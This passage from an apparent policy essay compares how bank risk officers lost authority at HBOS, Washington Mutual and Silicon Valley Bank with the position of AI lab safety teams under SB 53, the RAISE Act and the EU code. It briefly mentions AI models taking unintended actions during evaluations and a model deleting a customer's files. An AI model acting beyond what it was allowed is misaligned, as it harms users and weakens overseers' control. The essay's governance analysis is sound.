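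New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks.

These duties can help a safety team indirectly. If a framework promises a test before release, an executive who wants to skip the test is asking the company to break the law, and the team can tell them so. But the company writes the framework, and while California requires it to describe the internal governance that will ensure the framework's rules are carried out, the state does not specify who must be able to delay a release, whom that person reports to or who may dismiss them. A company could lawfully rewrite its framework to give its head of safety less authority, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

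The maximum penalty in California is $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Damage to a company's reputation might be a stronger deterrent, but the fine is far too small to outweigh the revenue from an early release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to bank regulation. Companies can choose to sign it as a way of showing that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter asks signatories to assign four responsibilities:

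- oversight of severe risks, for example by a committee of the board
- ownership of those risks, by executives who run research or product development
- support and monitoring, by an executive such as a CRO who does not run those activities
- assurance that the system works, for example by internal audit with outside help where appropriate

This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. Signatories also promise to give these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. In many cases, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a model, with exceptions such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

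Of the five signs of power, the code covers information, resources and access to the board fairly directly. It gives the risk executive no right to stop a release, and it has no equivalent of the OCC's rule that directors must approve the dismissal of a risk chief. It also lets companies adapt the arrangements to their own structure. Still, the penalties behind it are much larger than California's. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' revenue), whichever is higher.

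### Protection for employees who report

Whistleblower law protects individual critics without giving their function authority. SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it covers much of a safety team but leaves out many engineers who might notice a problem first. A company may not punish covered employees for telling the authorities, or a colleague with power to investigate, that it has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, keep the people who use it informed, and regularly update directors on the reports.

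A safety researcher could therefore report that her company had released a model without a promised test, and sue if it dismissed her for doing so. The law would help her much less if executives listened to her, overruled her and gave half her team's computing power to another project. Credit Suisse's risk staff lost influence mostly in ways like these. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect a wider group of workers, including contractors, but it too is about retaliation.

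American securities law gives whistleblowers a stronger incentive than SB 53 does. Under Dodd-Frank, a person whose information leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. SB 53 has no such reward, and its fines are capped at $1 million, so a percentage of one would seldom make up for a lost career at an AI company.

### Government evaluators and bank examiners

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft,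 would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm third parties.

Advance approval could strengthen a safety team, because the company would need the team's evidence to satisfy the regulator. It could also turn the team into a department that prepares applications, much as regulatory work has filled bank risk committees' agendas. Liability would make it more expensive to ignore internal warnings, since injured parties could use them in court. For the same reason, executives might discourage staff from writing warnings down.

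The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act resemble the examiners whom American supervisors assign to the largest banks year-round. Besides reviewing a bank's loans and trades, those examiners read minutes, question the CRO and ask whether the board saw a disputed decision, and their agency can issue orders. Evaluators who only tested models would check the safety team's results without protecting its position. They would help the team more if they could also see which of its objections executives had overruled, how many staff it had asked for and why its last head had left.

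Outsiders who work inside a firm can lose their independence too. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners who had become too deferential to the banks they watched. AI evaluators might be more exposed to this, because few people have the necessary skills and the companies they would check pay very well.

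Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. The OCC also gives a bank 18 months to comply after it crosses the $50 billion threshold, but few banks grow nearly as fast as an AI company.

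## Whether risk officers kept their authority in fast-growing banks

A risk officer in a fast-growing bank has to warn of losses that do not yet appear in the bank's figures. We saw earlier why, of two banks with equally good borrowers, the faster-growing one reports fewer bad loans. Following such a bank until its growth stops shows the officer's difficulty more clearly.

### How growth hides losses, and what happens when it ends

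Take the same three-year loans as before, but suppose that 6% of each year's lending is lost in the third year. A bank with steady lending then reports losses of 2%, while one whose lending doubles from €100 million to €200 million to €400 million reports 0.9%. When lending multiplies by g each year and the bank eventually loses a share d of what it lends,

reported loss rate = d / (1 + g + g²).

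A bank with flat lending (g = 1) reports a third of d, while a bank whose lending doubles (g = 2) reports a seventh. The fast-growing bank could therefore lose 14% of what it lent and report 2%, the same as a bank with flat lending that lost 6%.

The table follows the growing bank for two more years, in millions of euros, depending on what it does after the third year.

| Year | Lending keeps doubling | Lending stays at 400 | Lending returns to 100 |
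|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 lost on 700 (0.9%) | 6 lost on 700 (0.9%) | 6 lost on 700 (0.9%) |
| 4 | 12 lost on 1,400 (0.9%) | 12 lost on 1,000 (1.2%) | 12 lost on 700 (1.7%) |
| 5 | 24 lost on 2,800 (0.9%) | 24 lost on 1,200 (2.0%) | 24 lost on 600 (4.0%) |

If a risk officer asks for a cut in lending in the third year, the loss rate of 0.9% weakens her case. The rate stays at that level only if the bank keeps doubling its lending. If the bank does what she asks and returns to lending €100 million, the rate more than quadruples within two years. The bank loses the same €24 million in the fifth year either way, because it has already made those loans, but colleagues who watch only the rate may conclude that her caution caused the losses.

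### What happened to banks after fast loan growth

Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, looked for this pattern in 664 listed American banks between 1972 and 2013, each with at least $2 billion in assets in 2013 dollars. Every year they sorted the banks into four equal groups by loan growth over the previous three years, then compared how the groups performed afterward. Because they compared banks within the same year, a recession that hit all banks alike could not explain differences between the groups.

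Over the following three years, shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks returned about 7.4 percentage points a year less than shares in the slowest-growing quarter. The gap was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for size, valuation and recent share performance, and 4.3 points when they made the same adjustment using only other banks. The fast growers were also about five percentage points more likely to suffer a share price collapse, defined as a return among the worst 5% in the sample, which over three years meant losing about two-thirds of their value. There was no such difference in the first year, so an officer who predicted trouble within twelve months would usually have been wrong.

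The banks' accounts show the same delay. Provisions are the money a bank sets aside each year for loans it expects to go bad.

| Fastest-growing quarter compared with slowest | At the end of the fast growth | Three years later | Average for all banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of assets | 0.21 points higher | 0.16 points lower | 0.77% |
| Provisions as a share of loans | 0.38 points lower | 0.17 points higher | 0.68% |

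The arithmetic above could explain part of this reversal, since loss rates rise when growth slows even if the loans are no worse. But investors who understood this would already have paid less for the shares, and the poor returns suggest that they had not. Professional analysts were also too optimistic. They expected the fast growers' long-term earnings growth to be 1.9 percentage points a year higher than the slow growers', and three years later they still expected a gap of 1.2 points.

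The poor performance came mainly from loans that the banks' own staff had made. Growth in other assets did not predict poor returns, and profits and provisions did not deteriorate in the same way when a bank grew by buying other banks. In the published version, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2018) attribute the results to overoptimism about the risk of these loans among banks, analysts and investors. The working paper allows for two other explanations. Executives may have rewarded loan officers for volume, leading the officers to take risks their monitors could not observe, or executives may have known about the risks and hidden them.

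A risk officer who shares the general optimism will approve the loans whatever her rank. A risk officer needs better information if loan officers are hiding risks, and a way to reach the board without losing her job if the chief executive is hiding them. The study did not measure risk functions, so it does not show how often each problem arose.

The researchers also compared each bank with itself, which bears on the business-model explanation. In the two years after a period of fast growth, a bank's shares returned about 9 percentage points a year less than after its own periods of slow growth. A permanent appetite for risk cannot explain that difference, but an appetite that grows with a bank's opportunities could. Official inquiries into three failed banks give some idea of what happens to risk officers when a bank's appetite for risk grows in this way.

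### HBOS

The mortgage lender Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS. HBOS's total assets grew by about 10% a year, from £477 billion at the end of 2004 to £690 billion at the end of 2008, according to *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), an inquiry by Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and PRA. The riskiest parts of the bank grew much faster. In 2007 alone, loans rose by 22% in the Corporate Division, which lent heavily on commercial property, and by 38% in the International Division.

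HBOS raised the formal rank of its risk head as this growth began. In 2004 Paul Moore ran one branch of the risk function, Group Regulatory Risk, and reported to an executive director, Mike Ellis. In January 2005 the bank created the post of Group Risk Director, which reported to the chief executive, James Crosby, and carried a seat on the executive committee. The new director, Jo Dawson, came from sales, and Crosby had told the regulator that she needed to succeed in the job so that she could use it as a "launch pad for a more senior role". Although an index based on rank would have recorded an improvement, Dawson later told a parliamentary commission that her function had influence without authority and could not veto any decision. Two more directors had followed her by 2008, neither with a background in risk.

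Dawson's appointment also shows how quickly outside pressure can weaken. In January 2004 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank regulator, told HBOS that its controls were behind the industry's. It raised the bank's capital requirement from 9% to 9.5% and ordered a review by the accountants PwC. HBOS hired a head-hunter to look for a risk director outside the bank. PwC then reported that risk management was generally working well, though it warned that the structure depended on central risk staff having "teeth". Once the FSA had accepted the review, HBOS decided to appoint an insider because it was much cheaper. The FSA removed the extra capital requirement in December 2004.

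That month Moore, whom HBOS had just made redundant, told the FSA that the bank had dismissed him for doing his job well. He said that managers in the Retail Division were culturally unwilling to be challenged. In March 2005 Angela Smith, who was in charge of financial and operational risk, told the FSA that senior managers cared little about improving risk management in the business lines, and that the board had deliberately kept resources short. The FSA noted that she had been a candidate for Dawson's job, which might explain her negative tone. She left later that year. Ellis had retired in 2004, so by the end of 2005 HBOS had lost its three most senior and best-qualified risk staff.

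HBOS had its own auditor, KPMG, investigate Moore's allegations. KPMG interviewed 28 people and found no evidence that he had lost his job for doing it too well. It attributed his departure mainly to poor relationships with colleagues, and the non-executive directors were especially critical of him. The FCA and PRA later concluded that KPMG was the wrong choice, because it audited HBOS and Moore was a former KPMG partner. But they considered its review thorough, and Moore had not objected to KPMG at the start.

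Moore's dismissal is therefore disputed evidence that HBOS punished a critic. It is even weaker evidence that the bank ignored a warning about the loans that brought it down, because his complaint was about Retail and he told the FSA that he had good relations with the other divisions. The inquiry's findings on everyday lending are better evidence about risk officers' authority. When Corporate reached or exceeded its limits on lending to an industry, the risk committee typically raised them without properly considering the extra risk. In practice, the heads of Corporate and International approved large loans for each other's divisions. Central risk staff checked only a sample of loans, after approval, to see whether the business had followed the procedure. A committee meant to look at risks across the group met once, in January 2005.

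The divisions had their own risk staff, who worked beside the lenders. The bank tied their pay to their division's performance, and they became too close to its targets. The Credit Suisse case illustrated the same danger. Preparing for the new Basel capital rules took up much of the central team's time, so an outside requirement partly distracted it from checking the business.

In July 2008 HBOS's risk function told the board that the bank's ability to manage credit risk lagged behind the industry. On 1 October the bank needed emergency money from the Bank of England. It recognised £52.6 billion of losses for 2008 to 2011, including losses equal to 18% of loans in its Corporate division and 25% in its International division. The parliamentary commission's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, spoke of "catastrophic failures of management, governance and regulatory oversight". According to UK Parliament's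 *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013), the commission estimated that losses in Corporate, International and Treasury would have made HBOS insolvent whatever had happened to its funding. The panic of 2008 therefore determined when HBOS failed, but the commission blamed the failure itself on the bank's loans and investments, which a risk function exists to control.

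### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, an American mortgage bank, grew "with exceptional speed" through acquisitions, mainly in California, according to its former chief risk officer (Vanasek 2010, *Statement of James G. Vanasek*). It then tried to expand its branch network by up to 250 locations in twelve months. By mid-2005 its managers had decided to pursue riskier mortgages, including subprime loans to people with poor credit.

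From 1999 to 2005, James Vanasek was chief credit officer and later chief risk officer. His successor, Ronald Cathcart, headed risk for the whole company until April 2008. Both had senior titles, and Cathcart sent regular reports to the board. His department could set limits and reserves, but he told a Senate subcommittee that it had no control over how Long Beach, the bank's subprime lender, chose its customers or checked their applications (Cathcart, 2010, *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart*). Senior managers had planned the move into riskier lending a year before he arrived, which fits the business-model explanation.

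Vanasek began warning about risk while losses were still very low. From 1999 to 2003 the bank lost much less than 0.1% of its mortgage loans, partly because borrowers in trouble could sell their homes at a profit. At a management retreat in 2004, a senior executive praised the bank's advertising slogan, "The Power of Yes". Vanasek followed him on stage and told thousands of managers that they had to balance it with "The Wisdom of No". He also tried to cap high-risk loans, and proposed a full-page newspaper advertisement in which the bank would renounce the industry's worst practices. He admitted that the bank would lose customers and loan staff as a result. The chief executive never replied to the proposal. When the bank refused applications, loan staff threatened to leave for competitors such as Countrywide.

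Vanasek also tried to build up reserves for future losses. The bank's external auditor made him cut them from $1.8 billion to $1.3 billion as a condition of certifying the accounts. He blamed an accounting approach that based reserves on very recent losses. In a growing bank, this approach bases reserves on a misleadingly low loss rate, and the auditor will not let the risk officer set aside more even if she knows the rate is too low.

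Cathcart tried to win influence through daily work. He placed risk managers in each of the four business units, created a committee of business heads and tightened the criteria for subprime loans. He had some success with subprime, where new lending fell in 2006 and never reached the share managers had planned. But the business units had to carry out the controls, and internal reviewers kept finding that the units broke the bank's credit policies.

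In late 2007, Cathcart says, senior managers increasingly left him out of meetings about the growing crisis. He stopped receiving board papers in advance, and managers dropped him from board meeting agendas. He took his concerns to the bank's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. In February 2008 he told a director that managers had sidelined him so much that he could no longer do his job. The chairman fired him within several weeks, and regulators seized the bank that September. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* calls the collapse the largest bank failure in American history.

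Both risk officers were defending their own records when they testified. Executives instead told the Senate that they had tried to reduce the bank's subprime risks and, like almost everyone else, had not foreseen the fall in house prices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu executives testify before Senate, defend their job performance*. The accounts are partly compatible, because Cathcart also describes a reduction in subprime lending, but they differ over whether senior managers wanted that reduction.

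The officers' complaints about weak controls have independent support. According to the Senate's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Office of Thrift Supervision repeatedly found serious problems in the bank's lending and risk management from 2004 to 2008. Each time, the bank promised to correct them but did not, and the agency took no enforcement action until the losses reached billions of dollars. Cathcart, who had worked under three regulators, said the agency essentially believed in self-regulation. Its oversight did little to strengthen his position because managers had no reason to fear it.

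### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and their investors. As money poured into that industry, the assets of the bank's parent company roughly tripled, from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

Federal Reserve rules required a bank of SVB's size to have a chief risk officer, but for much of 2022 nobody did the job. Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023) reports that Laura Izurieta stopped doing it in April, although she stayed with the company until October. Her successor, Kim Olson, started in December and worked from New York, across the country from most of the bank's leaders.

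The best-documented warnings came from supervisors. A review led by Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found that the Fed's own staff did not fully appreciate Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses as it grew larger and more complex, and did not do enough to get the problems they identified fixed (Federal Reserve, 2023). The review also blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. According to Fortune (2023), the Federal Reserve blamed weakened regulation as well.

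Olson had been in the job for at most about three months when the bank failed in March 2023. Depositors had learned of its bond losses and rushed to withdraw their money.

The bank bought most of the bonds before Izurieta stepped back, so the vacancy cannot explain the purchases. Having a chief risk officer had not been enough to stop the danger from building up. The vacancy may help explain why the bank did not protect itself in 2022, when interest rates were rising fast and an experienced risk officer might have pressed it to accept a small loss early. The bank's managers left the post empty for eight months, so they may not have valued it much even when it was filled.

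Barr's review was critical, but it was the Federal Reserve's inquiry into its own supervision. In March 2026 Michelle Bowman, his successor as vice chair for supervision, said the Federal Reserve had hired an outside party to examine the failure again, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

### How the officers lost authority, and what might have stopped it

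None of the three banks abolished its risk function. The table shows what happened instead and, for each step, a formal protection that could have blocked it.

| How officers lost authority | Where it happened | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy | Silicon Valley Bank had nobody acting as CRO for about eight months | A named deputy takes over at once, and the bank cannot raise risk limits until the board fills the post |
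| Exclusion from meetings | Washington Mutual's managers dropped Cathcart from board agendas | The CRO has a right to receive board papers, attend and add items to the agenda |
| Limits raised after breaches | HBOS raised Corporate's limits when lending reached them | Only the board's risk committee can raise a limit, and the breach stays in its reports until lending falls below the old one |
| Dismissal | Washington Mutual's chairman dismissed Cathcart | The board hears the CRO in private before it votes, and the bank explains the decision to its supervisor |
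| Too few staff for the volume of business | HBOS's central team checked samples of loans after approval | Lending must slow if the share of loans that risk staff check falls below a set level |
| Inexperienced successors | HBOS had three risk directors in three years, none of them specialists | The CRO must have worked in risk and serves a minimum term |

Requiring the board to approve a risk officer's dismissal is the best-known protection, but it might not have saved Moore or Cathcart. HBOS's non-executive directors were among Moore's harshest critics, so they would probably have approved his removal. At Washington Mutual, Cathcart had already spoken to a director and to the supervisor before the chairman dismissed him. A hearing before the whole board would have obliged every director to listen to his loss estimates, but it would have helped only if some of them had been willing to act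 on them.

Moore wanted risk officers to report to non-executive directors, because executives are responsible for growth. But he doubted that HBOS's directors were always qualified for the role, according to City A.M.'s *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned*. The FCA and PRA had similar doubts. Only one of the bank's non-executives had ever worked in a bank's operations, and he joined in 2007. The director who chaired the committee overseeing risk in the Corporate division said he knew banking only from the borrower's side. Reporting to these directors would have protected risk officers from the chief executive, but the directors could not have judged whether the risk officers were right.

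A staff shortage is easier to overlook, because it can weaken the risk function without anyone deciding to. If a team can check every loan this year and lending then grows by 22% a year, the same team can check only 55% of loans three years later. At HBOS in 2008, so many corporate loans deteriorated that the team of bad-loan specialists could not reclassify them quickly enough, which delayed decisions and made the final losses larger.

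During growth, the rules on limits, vacancies and staffing have an advantage over the others because they take effect whether or not anybody believes the risk officer. One such rule requires lending to slow when checks fall below a set level. A risk officer who uses her access to the board still has to persuade directors that losses are coming, even though the loss rate will stay low for years. Executives can ask the board to change the lending rule, but then they have to explain why a bank with more loans needs fewer checks.

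### Fast-growing banks that did not fail

All three banks are in this section because they failed and officials investigated them. The loan-growth study suggests that such failures are unusual even among fast-growing banks. Only 5% of all the returns in its sample counted as a collapse, and the fastest growers made up a quarter of the sample, so even if every collapse had happened to a fast grower, four-fifths of the fast growers would have avoided one. Some of the banks that avoided collapse may have had powerful risk officers, while others may have ignored theirs, raised every limit and been lucky. The three cases show how officers can lose authority during growth, but not how often this happens or how much it adds to the chance of failure.

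Failure also affects which warnings people remember. Vanasek's remark about the wisdom of "no" became evidence in a Senate hearing because house prices fell. If they had kept rising for another ten years, it might have looked like the complaint of a man who had lost his bank good business. Risk officers at other banks have surely given warnings that turned out to be wrong, but legislatures don't hold hearings about those.

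HBOS allows a partial comparison, because its risk function was weaker in some divisions than in others. Peter Hickman, the last of its three risk directors, said the function challenged the Retail division much more effectively than Corporate. According to the FCA and PRA, Retail's assets grew by 6% a year from 2004 to 2008, half as fast as Corporate's, and it lost 3% of its loans, compared with 18% at Corporate. This fits the idea that effective challenge limits both growth and losses. But Retail lent mostly against people's homes, which is usually safer than lending to property developers, and its slower growth may have made it easier to challenge. Moore, who worked at HBOS earlier, had however found Retail the hardest division to deal with.

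Cathcart's record on subprime lending is closer to a success under pressure. Some senior managers wanted to expand quickly, but his department tightened the lending criteria, and new lending fell. But borrowers at Long Beach were also defaulting unusually early, which would have given managers their own reason to hold back. Early defaults are one of the few kinds of loss that soon show up even during rapid growth, so he may have won that argument partly because the evidence arrived while he still had a say in decisions.

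## How far findings about banks apply to AI labs

Ronald Cathcart could support his case for tighter lending by pointing to borrowers who had defaulted unusually early. A safety researcher who opposes releasing an AI model usually has only test results and an argument about what people outside the lab might do with it. Most differences between the two jobs leave the safety researcher in a weaker position than a bank's risk officer, though a few favor the researcher.

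### Whose losses are at stake

*Risk‐Taking and Risk Management by Banks* (Stulz, 2022) says that a bank's risk function serves the bank's shareholders. A risk officer who warns of insolvency is therefore telling the shareholders that they could lose their own money. The harm that lab safety teams look for would fall mostly on people other than the lab's owners. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

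Like a bank's shareholders, the owners of an AI company can lose no more than the company is worth. If the company is worth €100 billion and a release causes €1 trillion of damage, other people bear nine-tenths of the loss even if a court takes everything the company has.

An AI safety team is in a weaker position when a harm would fall on outsiders rather than on the company. If thieves steal a model's weights, or a model deletes a customer's files, the company suffers directly, and the team can argue just as a bank's risk officer would. Leaders may also care about outsiders even when the company has nothing to lose, but the team's influence then depends on that concern lasting.

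The difference also limits what the bank studies can show about AI labs. A bank that stays solvent protects its depositors and taxpayers from losses, so a risk function that serves the owners also does outsiders some good. But an AI company could prosper even while its model helped someone harm outsiders.

### Prices and past losses

Risk officers can often put a dollar figure on the risks they object to. In an example from Stulz, a bank with $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of equity wants no more than a 0.06% chance of failing within a year. Its risk staff estimate the loss that it has only a 0.06% chance of exceeding, known as its value at risk. If that loss is $15 billion, more than its equity, the bank has to reduce its risk or raise more equity. The staff can make the same estimate for each trading desk, then set the desk a limit or charge it for the risk it adds. A trader who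 wants a higher limit has to show that the extra profit justifies the risk, and another desk may have to accept a lower limit.

Nobody at an AI lab can give the product team a comparable figure for a release. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford-led review, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) list the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. They found little research that estimates the size of frontier AI risks, and they consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with so much uncertainty and so many hard-to-quantify harms. Researchers have made some progress on cyberattacks, building nine risk models by splitting attacks into steps, comparing them with attacks made without AI, and combining the estimates for each step. But in most release decisions, executives still have to weigh a revenue forecast in dollars against an unquantified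 warning, which puts the safety team at a disadvantage.

Banks also have long records of which borrowers defaulted. Ziosi and colleagues describe the historical data on unlikely but very severe AI harms as sparse or absent, and a clean record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a company has released 30 models without a catastrophe. The chance of such a record would be 74% if each release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe and 97% if each carried a 0.1% risk, so the record is little help in telling which risk the company faces.

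Labs can learn from smaller incidents. For example, Anthropic has investigated unintended actions that its models took during evaluations. Public databases also collect AI incident reports, but reporting is voluntary and their records are hard to combine.

A long loss record gives banks less of an advantage than it seems to, because it can also mislead. Washington Mutual's mortgage losses were tiny for years before it failed. Safety teams can also test for some dangers in advance, which credit officers can't do. Evaluators can ask a model to break into a test network, but a bank can't make a borrower default to see what happens. These tests produce evidence before anyone has lost anything, though the results are open to dispute. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have, and that small changes in a prompt can change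 the result. Even a perfect test of what a model can do would not show how likely anyone is to use it for harm.

### Limits without numbers

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but not how much harm is likely to follow.

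Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, most of them taken from older high-risk industries. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity, and none set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. OpenAI was more precise than most about capabilities. One of its thresholds for self-improving AI is a generational advance in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The scores cover only what companies had published by late 2025, and the companies' internal rules may be more precise.

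Vague limits weaken a safety team because executives can get around them without changing them. When HBOS and Credit Suisse wanted to exceed a limit, somebody had to approve a higher number. But if an AI lab's framework limits only "meaningful" help to an attacker, executives can decide that the help is not meaningful.

A risk limit can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists, and the baseline may be a competitor's model. Suppose companies take turns releasing models, and each allows its model to be up to 10% riskier than the most dangerous one already available. If every release reaches that limit, the risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though no company has exceeded its limit.

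AI labs also have no agreed way to add up their risks, whereas a bank can combine its desks' values at risk into one figure. Ziosi and colleagues found no settled method for combining, say, a higher risk of cyberattacks with a lower risk of biological weapons, and no agreement on whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to rule out a model.

### Who stands behind the safety team

A chief risk officer at one of the largest American banks can raise a dispute with examiners who work there year-round. Lab safety teams have much less outside support. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. None of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Outside evaluations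 also focus on narrow technical questions and rarely cover how a company governs itself, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

The gap in outside supervision between banks and AI labs has narrowed since August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models and fine companies. The gap is also smaller where bank supervisors are timid, as the Office of Thrift Supervision was when Cathcart took his concerns to it.

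### Researchers who check what they build

In the three lines model, the credit officer who checks a loan is not the person who arranged it. Many safety researchers at AI labs, however, both train models and test them. Anthropic, for example, describes a team that develops methods and data for training Claude to be helpful and harmless, works on Claude's persona, and tests whether the company's models stay honest and harmless. The training is first-line work and the testing is second-line work.

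Safety researchers who both train and test a model have better access than most risk officers. They know how the model was built, and the company can't finish it without them. But they may also be evaluating their own work. Suppose a team trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then reports that it refuses 98% of them. Other testers using different prompts might get 85%, but the team that trained the model has little reason to look for those prompts.

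Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor interviewed 19 people in financial services for *Blurred lines* and found that the division the model draws between the lines is often unclear in practice. The lines overlap more in AI labs than in banks, because building a safeguard and judging it require the same technical skill.

Schuett argues that companies should probably not give second-line duties to technical safety teams, since those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He would give the work mainly to risk, legal and compliance staff. That would make the second line more independent, but its staff might not be able to tell whether a test was any good. Lack of expertise is already a weakness of risk functions in banks. It may be better to divide the work by task, so that the people who train a model or build its filters do not also run the tests used to decide whether to release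 it.

Even then, formally separating the two roles may not be enough. Stulz points out that a risk manager with a separate reporting line may still hope to move into the business he monitors. A researcher who tests this year's model may similarly want to help train the next one.

Stelling and colleagues also could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to release models, belongs to the first line or the second. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that a chief risk officer challenge risk decisions without making them. An officer who approves releases can also stop them, which many risk officers cannot do. But after approving a release, the officer has a reason to defend it when problems appear.

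### The threat to leave

Bank risk staff tend to earn less than the people they check, and a bank can usually replace them. Leading AI researchers are scarce, and rivals compete to hire them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes offers that are hard to refuse and prized recruits who left Meta soon after joining, some of them for OpenAI. If safety researchers are in similar demand, they can hurt a company that ignores them by leaving for a rival, which few bank risk officers can do.

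*What if AI safety employees unionised* points out that people who resign lose all their bargaining power with their old employer. Brookings' *Researchers united* adds that others take the place of those who leave, often with similar ideas. Suppose eight of a team's 20 researchers want to delay a release. If five of them resign and the company replaces them with people who are happy with its plans, the team still has 20 members, but only three favour delay.

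A threat works better when many people make it together and nobody has to carry it out. According to *AI safety has 12 months left*, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's red lines in its dispute with the Department of War. The letter shows that staff at rival companies can act together, but not that they could delay a release.

The post also warns that the threat to leave works only while companies can't replace the people who go, and that AI that does research could soon replace them. Some of the researchers in Axios' account share that worry. A reply to *AI safety has 12 months left* suggests that safety researchers may never have had any power of their own, if companies fund their work mainly to keep star capabilities researchers happy. In that case, a safety team's bargaining power depends on how much those colleagues care about safety. None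 of these sources measures how often a threat to leave has changed a decision, so safety teams would be unwise to rely on such threats in place of formal rights.

### The case that the comparison misleads

Bank researchers could test whether risk functions work because they could measure an outcome, mostly the bank's share price. Labs have no equivalent measure. If a model helped someone plan an attack, the company's shares might not fall, because investigators might never trace the attack to the model. The shares might rise if customers loved a dangerous model. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own, and the share price of its parent, Alphabet, depends on many other things.

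Stulz doubts these measures even for banks. Risk functions do not target share returns or losses on the worst trading days, so a link with either needs an explanation. A bank can also manage its risks well, knowingly accept a very small chance of disaster, and be unlucky. One catastrophe at one lab would therefore reveal little about the quality of its safety function, and with only about a dozen companies to compare, researchers could not average out the luck. The bank studies do not prove that a lab's head of safety needs a higher rank, because their statistics come from a field where the outcome could be measured.

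The objection holds for the numbers, such as Ellul and Yerramilli's estimate of 5.4% lower tail risk, which has no meaning for a lab. It is weaker against the mechanism behind them, in which a firm pays some employees to make it grow and has them checked by colleagues who are not paid for growth. The best evidence for this mechanism does not use share prices. It is the study Stulz cites, in which risk managers' checks reduced loan defaults.

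The mechanism can work in a lab only if the people doing the checking gain little from growth themselves, which may not be true. Axios reports that some researchers want equity in companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI before they go public. A safety researcher with €2 million of shares would gain €100,000 if a release raised the price by 5%. Ellul and Yerramilli left CROs' shares out of their pay measure because of this kind of incentive. The checkers must also be able to recognise a dangerous model, which is harder than recognising a bad loan. The mechanism is therefore probably weaker in labs, but it is likely to fail in similar ways.

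Stelling and colleagues' scores for twelve AI companies give some support to borrowing banks' governance structures, but not their methods of measuring risk. A company that combined the best published practices of all twelve would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

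### Which bank findings carry over

Findings about how people inside a bank gain and lose authority apply best to AI labs, while findings that depend on the size of past losses apply worst.

| Finding about banks | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executives can weaken a risk function through vacancies, exclusion from meetings or dismissal | Yes | A company can do this to any internal critic, whatever the risk |
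| Checks fall behind when business grows faster than the risk staff | Yes | Every new model needs testing, as every loan needs checking |
| Staff who work closely with the business gain information but lose independence | Yes, perhaps more strongly | Many safety researchers help to build the model |
| A firm's appetite for risk shapes its risk function | Yes | Leaders choose how much authority a safety team gets, and can change their minds |
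| Fast growth makes losses look small | Weakly | Harm from a model may also appear late, but labs have no loss rate to distort |
| Banks did better when the CRO reported to the board | Weakly | The result rests on thirteen banks, and a lab's directors would have to care about harm to outsiders |
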